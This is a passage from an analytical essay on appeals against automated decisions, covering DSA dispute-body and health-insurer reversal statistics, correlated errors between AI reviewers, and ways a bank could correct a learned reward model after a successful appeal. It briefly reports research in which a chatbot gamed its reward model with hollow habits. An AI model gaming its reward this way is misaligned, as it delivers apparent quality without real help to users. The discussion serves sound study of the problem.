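| Share of those that went against the platform | 59% | 74% |

The number of decisions with a real review is small because platforms often don't send the content. In the first period, the Centre made another 7,378 decisions by default, finding for the user because it had nothing to examine. Users won 88 percent of all decisions if these defaults count as wins, but 59 percent of the cases the Centre reviewed.

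Winning by default can mean little to a user whose account was suspended. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of the cases decided by March 2026. The Centre sided with the user in only 35 percent of the cases where it could examine the content, and users won the other decided cases by default. The Centre says it hears every week from users frustrated by this, since its decisions don't bind the platform and a default gives the platform no argument about why the suspension was wrong.

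The rise from 59 to 74 percent may reflect a change in the mix of cases rather than worse decisions by platforms. Between April and September 2026, fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes. The Centre found a breach of the rules in 86 percent of more than 1,000 cases in which a platform had left up a suspected scam after someone reported it. More cases of that kind would raise the average even if platforms made no more mistakes than before. These cases are also complaints about other people's posts, so they have little in common with an applicant's appeal against a refusal. In the earlier period, the Centre overturned 63 percent of decisions to leave content up and 52 percent of decisions to remove it.

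#### Winning and getting the post back

Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for the German dispute body User Rights, report its case figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1 percent of cases with a substantive legal review. A favourable decision helps the user only if the platform carries it out.

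The platforms' responses varied widely. Complainants got the result they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok and 53 percent at LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7 percent at Meta's platforms. A user's chances could therefore depend heavily on the platform, even with the same argument and the same reviewer.

Platforms can also correct a decision at the start of the process. User Rights sends them the complainant's explanation and invites them to reconsider, and 35.8 percent of its completed cases ended with a correction at this stage. This suggests that many complaints could be resolved by having the platform review the decision again with the user's explanation. At one platform, though, the rate was only about 2 percent.

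The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarises an external study, which concluded in November 2026 that out-of-court settlement works but depends on good-faith cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked the public for evidence on how this process and the platforms' internal complaints systems are working.

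### Appeals against health insurers

American health insurance has a longer record of appeals, and the refusals are more serious. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, compiles the figures from insurers' reports. In plans sold on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov, insurers refused 19 percent of claims from in-network providers in 2023, or about 73 million claims. Patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 44 percent of those appealed.

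The pattern is different in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled people. According to KFF, insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. People appealed 11.7 percent of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the refusals they appealed.

Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals, people appealed 117 and won about 96 of those appeals. This success rate of about four in five applies only to the refusals that people appealed. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, about 96 of those refusals were wrong and 21 were right. Nobody reviewed the other 883, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 96 to 979.

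In general, if people appeal a share a of refusals and win a share w of those appeals, the share of wrong refusals lies between

a × w and 1 − a × (1 − w).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − a, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. A low appeal rate therefore makes the success rate nearly useless as a measure of the whole system, even if the number of appeals is large.

An appeal doesn't always reveal whether the first decision was wrong, though both limits assume it does. A doctor may leave out a test result and then send it with the appeal. The insurer is right to reverse its refusal, even though the refusal was correct given what it knew at the time. In the terms Freiesleben and colleagues use for evidence a model never considered, the test result overruled the refusal without exposing a fault in how the insurer reached it.

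In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, a large insurer, alleging that it used a model called nH Predict to cut short payments for care after a hospital stay. They put the model's error rate at 90 percent because patients had won about nine in ten appeals, but they also said that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. Those two figures are compatible with any error rate from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent, depending on how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong. UnitedHealth says that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. As the plaintiffs describe it, nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing her with earlier patients, so it is a predictor of outcomes and not a reward model.

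The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Some appeal because they have unusually good evidence, so their success rate would overestimate how often people in general would succeed. Other people with strong cases never appeal because they are ill or don't know they can. Landau and colleagues note that low-income people find it especially hard to contest a cut or refusal of government benefits, because few can afford a lawyer and the paperwork takes time away from work or caring for others.

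To learn its error rate, an organisation would have to review refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose the bank picks 200 refused applications at random and has officers decide them afresh without seeing the caseworker's answer. If they would approve 30, the estimated error rate is 15 percent, with a margin of about five percentage points either way. This is far more informative than thousands of appeals, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. The estimate still depends on the officers' judgement, and if they mark applicants down for parental leave as the caseworker does, it will miss those errors.

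Reversal figures are still useful as a warning. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may indicate a flawed system. If half of the bank's successful appeals came from parents returning from leave, the bank would have good reason to examine how its caseworker treats gaps, whatever the overall error rate. A low rate of challenges offers little reassurance, since it could mean either that decisions are good or that appealing is difficult.

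### Software that hears appeals

Human review is slow as well as costly. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. A language model could do some of the work without deciding the appeal. It could translate a complaint, find the relevant rule, request missing documents, or check that the dates in the employer's letter cover the whole eleven-month gap. A person can verify each of these tasks quickly.

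Letting a model decide the appeal is a bigger step. Its supporters could point out that human reviewers can tire or resent being asked to overrule a colleague, which a model would not, and that a model would be cheap enough to run on every refusal, including those nobody appealed. Checking every refusal would solve much of the selection problem and give a review to people who are afraid to ask for one.

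An appeal to a second model works only if that model makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 1,000 applicants ought to get loans, and the first model wrongly refuses 100 of them. All 100 appeal to a second model that also wrongly refuses one deserving applicant in ten. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second will repeat about 10 of the 100 refusals. If it learned from the same loan officers' choices as the first, it might repeat 80. Its accuracy on all 1,000 applicants could be the same in both cases, so the bank couldn't tell from an ordinary accuracy test which kind of reviewer it had.

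Buying the second model from another company may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. Those models are now old, but the pattern suggests that better models won't automatically make more independent errors.

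Agreement between the two models can also mislead the human who supervises them. An officer who sees that a separate AI reviewer upheld the caseworker's decision to refuse the woman may take this as confirmation. But if both models learned the officers' dislike of gaps, the reviewer's agreement is not independent confirmation.

The bank could make the reviewer more independent by training it on something other than the officers' choices, or by requiring it to apply a written lending standard and cite the evidence for each step. It should then test the reviewer on the caseworker's known mistakes instead of ordinary files, for example by collecting refusals that people had overturned under the written standard and counting how many the reviewer also overturns. The bank should break this count down by kind of mistake, because a reviewer that caught 90 percent of the mistakes might still uphold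 every refusal of a parent returning from leave.

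## Correcting the system after a successful appeal

Suppose a reviewer agrees with the woman that the bank should have lent to her. The bank can override the caseworker and pay out the loan. It can correct the file that the caseworker used, so that it shows parental leave instead of an unexplained gap. Or it can change the system, so that the next parent with a similar file gets a loan without having to appeal.

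An override gives her the loan, but the caseworker will find the same gap in her file if she applies for a mortgage next year. Correcting the file should prevent that, but it doesn't help other parents. The bank can run her corrected file through the caseworker to find out whether the system also needs changing. If the caseworker approves it, the fault was probably in the record. If it still refuses, other parents with accurate files are probably losing loans too.

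### Turning a reversal into a training label

The usual way to change a system with a learned reward is to retrain it. The bank's developers add the reversed case to the officers' choices as a new preference label, which records that approving this application was better than refusing it. They retrain the reward model on the enlarged data, then use its new scores to retrain the caseworker. Retraining the reward model alone would change nothing for applicants, because the caseworker doesn't use it to decide applications.

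The label has to match the reason for the reversal. If the reviewer relied on the employer's letter, the label should be attached to the version of the file that includes the letter. Attaching it to the original file would teach the model to approve people with unexplained gaps, even though no reviewer decided that. If someone wins an appeal by default because the organisation sent no evidence, the appeal shouldn't produce a label.

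Even a correct label may have too little effect to matter. Suppose, as before, that the officers preferred refusal in 67 of the 100 old applications that the reward model treats like the woman's. The reward gap that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of the ratio of refusals to approvals. Her label adds one approval, so the gap falls from ln(67/33) ≈ 0.71 to ln(67/34) ≈ 0.68. The developers could count her label more than once, and the table shows how this affects a caseworker that starts with even odds and has a penalty weight of 0.5.

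| Times her label counts | Reward gap in favour of refusal | Trained chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 71% |
| 34 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | −0.21 | 39% |

Once her label counts more than 34 times, approval becomes the more likely answer. But the model treats the other 100 applications like hers, so it now favours approving all of them, including those from people whose gaps nobody has explained. Because the reward model calculates every score with the same internal weights, training heavily on her file can also shift the scores of otherwise unrelated files that share its wording or her occupation. The model could instead memorise her file, which would correct her score without helping the next parent.

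The bank would do better to collect more cases like hers than to repeat hers in the data. Reviewers could look for old applications from other parents on leave and relabel those that the officers got wrong. Otherwise the old labels stay in the data and outweigh hers. These applications may be hard to find, since many files will record only a gap and not the reason for it.

### Checking the correction on held-out cases

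Before using the retrained caseworker, the developers can test it on held-out cases, meaning files that they kept out of training. They need several kinds:

- **Other parents returning from leave** who otherwise meet the bank's criteria. The caseworker should now approve them.
- **Applicants who resemble the woman but lack her reason**, such as someone with an unexplained eleven-month gap. Her appeal gives the bank no reason to treat them differently.
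- **A random sample of ordinary applications**, to reveal side effects.

Retraining can change some decisions by chance, even on identical data, so the developers should also retrain without the new label, preferably several times, and compare the two sets of results. The random sample has to be fairly large. If none of 300 decisions changes, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all such decisions changed. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that could still mean almost 1,000 changed decisions.

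An experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's average accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling chatbot with a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. The chatbot picked up habits that raised its reward without improving its replies, and eventually began about 60 percent of them with "Okay". They then built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the better reply avoided all the habits they had identified and the worse one showed at least one. They added these pairs to about 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model.

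The corrected reward model's accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 percent. A new chatbot trained with it again got worse on an outside benchmark while its reward kept rising, but its bad habits were mostly different from the earlier chatbot's. This is partly good news for someone who has won an appeal, because the correction seems to have removed much of what it targeted. But the correction took thousands of examples, and the accuracy figure didn't reflect the new problems.

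Another weakness of the new pairs was that Baldo and colleagues accepted a reply as the better one only if the old reward model had also scored it highly. If the bank filtered its new labels this way, it would tend to throw out the cases where a reviewer had overruled the model.

#### Learning only the correction

Developers can also keep the old reward and add a correction learned by a second model. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this for hand-written rewards. Training penalises nonzero corrections where the old reward already ranked two outcomes correctly. Where the old reward ranked them wrongly, training encourages the correction to lower the worse outcome's score rather than raise the better one's.

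In four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, the method matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried. Without the penalties, its results were worse and much less stable. They also observe that small changes in a reward can cause large changes in a policy's performance, which is another reason for the bank to test the caseworker as well as the reward model. However, they simulated the preferences from a known correct reward. The bank has no such reward, and its officers and reviewers may disagree about what a correct decision is.

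### Adding an exception outside the model

The bank could instead leave its reward model unchanged and lower its score in particular cases. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reduction a patch. Each patch has a width and is centred on a case that someone has judged the reward model to score too highly. The full reduction applies at the centre and falls to 61 percent at a distance of one width, 14 percent at two and 1 percent at three. Before accepting a patch, their system checks it against examples of behaviour it should preserve, and rejects or narrows the patch if it lowers the reward for those examples.

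Whoever sets the width decides which cases count as alike. A reviewer would want to base that decision on the reason for the reversal, but the patch uses distance in the model's internal representation, where a parent on leave might be closer to someone who was unemployed than to another parent.

Malomgré and Simoens tested patches on simulated robots. In one simulation, patches that discouraged robots from crowding each other reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. In the other, the new rules conflicted both with the examples the reward model had learned from and with what the task rewarded, and the patches reduced violations only from 88.4 to 80.2 percent. A penalty that checked the rules at every step cut violations to 1.9 percent, but the robot barely moved. A gentler version of that penalty reduced violations about as much and preserved more of the robot's performance, though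 much less than the patches did. Most of these last runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the figures are exploratory.

The bank's problem is like the second simulation, because a correction about parental leave would conflict with many of its officers' choices. A patch might weaken the caseworker's tendency to refuse parents but not end it.

Baldo and colleagues also got better results by correcting the reward from outside. During training, a language model looked for bad habits in the chatbot's replies and described each one, and a second model subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every habit it found in a reply. Towards the end of training, the chatbot scored 3.84 on the benchmark, compared with 3.39 without the penalties. Anyone can read and dispute these descriptions, which is an advantage over a patch. But the most common habits became rarer but didn't disappear,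 so an applicant couldn't rely on such a penalty to decide her own case.

A fix that works for one lender may not work for another. *BiasReducer* (2026), a study of targeted edits to reward models, found that the most useful edits varied across datasets and models.

### Editing the model directly

Model editing changes a small part of a trained model to alter one thing it has learned. Leofante and colleagues mention FIND, a system that shows people word clouds of what individual neurons in a text classifier respond to. People can switch off the neurons they object to, and developers then fine-tune the classifier to work without them. If a neuron in the bank's caseworker responded to gaps in employment, a reviewer could in principle have it switched off.

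Most of the evidence on editing concerns facts stored in language models, and recent tests have been much less favourable than earlier ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers. On average, the edited model answered 38.5 percent of those questions correctly, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96 percent. Those studies had fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote, and stopped its output at the right length. In the 2025 tests, single edits had minor side effects, but after 1,000 edits in a row the success rate fell to about 10 percent.

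An edit can also make a model give the new answer in response to a name, even when the word "not" makes that answer wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say, for example, that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. The models often also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". With one common method, a Llama model gave the new answer to 98 percent of plain questions in one dataset and to 69 percent of the negated ones. On another dataset, it gave the new answer to only 6 percent of negated questions, so the problem is less uniform than Liu and colleagues suggest. If the problem carried over to lending, an edit meant to help parents on leave might also help an applicant whose file said he had not taken leave.

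Correcting one fact in a model often leaves related facts uncorrected. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports research in which edits to a model's parameters carried over to fewer than half of the linked facts, while corrections supplied in the prompt did better. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on model editing, warns that earlier edits may be lost as new ones accumulate. Newer methods may cope better, and *SUIT* (2025) presents one that held up substantially better than a strong rival over 5,000 edits. Still, none of these tests involved a decision about a person. A bank that edited its AI caseworker after every successful appeal would need to recheck all its earlier corrections each time.

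### Changing a written rule

If the bank decides by a rubric, it can write down the exception that parental leave counts as continuous employment if the employer kept the job open. The exception then covers the next parent without retraining, provided the grader recognises that it applies. As with the corrections to ArgEval's graphs, a mistake would also affect later cases, but the wording would at least show whom the exception covered.

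A bank that keeps its learned caseworker can still add a rule outside the model. Software could subtract documented leave from the employment gap before the model processes the file, though the missing payslips might still affect the result. Or an officer could decide the case from scratch whenever the model refuses an applicant with documented leave. This takes staff time, but it doesn't require the model to have learned anything.

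### What a later reviewer needs

When another parent appeals a year later, her reviewer will want to know why the first parent won and whether the bank's correction worked. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers update for as long as a system is in use. It covers how they designed the reward, how they collect data and retrain, and how people can contest decisions. It also lists events that should trigger a review of the system, and includes a changelog with the reason for each update. The bank could list three successful appeals on the same ground as one of those events. But a Reward Report describes a whole system, so it wouldn't show what happened to one applicant.

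Akhtar and Freeman's design for reviewing AI-generated metadata keeps a record of each decision. The record contains a snapshot of the evidence, the model and prompt versions, the scores before and after review, and the reviewer's identity and reason for every human change. Akhtar and Freeman also propose that staff be able to add entries but not alter or delete them, so that an argument a reviewer rejected stays on record. The demonstration software, however, overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time.

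Nobody can recalculate a learned reward from such a record, so the bank would have to keep the models as well.

| What the reviewer wants to find out | What the bank must have kept |
|---|---|
| Whether the first refusal rested on a false entry | The file exactly as the caseworker read it |
| Whether the same caseworker would refuse again | The model, its prompt and its settings |
| Whether officers tended to mark down parental leave | The preference data, including who made each choice |
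| Whether the reversal applies to other people | The reviewer's reason and the evidence for it |
| Whether the correction worked | The new labels or rules, and the held-out results before and after |

Reviewers can easily leave out the reason for a reversal, which is hard to reconstruct later. If they write only "overturned on review", readers can't tell whether the caseworker was wrong, the file was wrong or the applicant sent something new, and each of these needs a different label.

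The bank also needs to know which reversals were used to train each model, in case a reversal turns out to be mistaken. In Akhtar and Freeman's design, withdrawing a precedent would flag the later decisions that relied on it. But a label's influence spreads through the whole reward model, so if the employer's letter were found to be forged, the bank might have to retrain without that label and compare the results.

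### Whose appeals train the model

Training on appeals gives more influence to people who can appeal. Suppose the caseworker wrongly refuses 1,000 salaried applicants and 1,000 casual workers. If 10 percent of the salaried applicants and 1 percent of the casual workers appeal, and nine in ten appeals succeed, the bank gets 90 new labels from the first group and 9 from the second. The retrained caseworker may make fewer mistakes about salaried applicants but as many as before about casual workers.

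No study appears to have measured this effect for appeals, but similar feedback occurs elsewhere. Gilbert and colleagues cite predictive policing, where software sends more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, which can amplify racial bias in the arrests. Their template includes questions for developers about whether their data could suffer from sampling bias and whether the learning method accounts for it. The bank could count each casual worker's label ten times, but then nine people would represent a thousand, and those nine may be unusual in having had help with their appeals. A better source of labels would be the random sample of unappealed refusals that the bank could review to estimate its error rate.

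Organised challengers could also use appeals to steer the reward. In the example with 100 similar applications, 35 successful appeals would be enough to make approval the favoured answer for the whole group. A loan broker could find 35 clients with strong cases and send the same polished letter for each. Even if every reversal were correct, the reward model could learn to favour the broker's phrasing rather than the facts. Systems that learn from the public already face this difficulty. Meta designed BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in 2022, to improve through users' feedback without learning from unhelpful or dangerous responses.

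People often need to compare cases to discover that a system treats them badly, so the bank shouldn't suspect appeals just because they are organised. It should judge them by their reasons rather than their number. It could hold back new labels until a second reviewer has verified them, limit the weight given to cases from any one representative, and test the retrained model on the same facts in different words. A written rule is harder to steer by sending many appeals, because someone has to accept the reason for changing it and a hundred identical letters contain only one reason.

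The bank can also influence the reward. It could pay every successful applicant but quietly train only on the reversals that cost it little. To detect this, a regulator would need a list of all the reversals, with the bank's reason for each one it left out of training.
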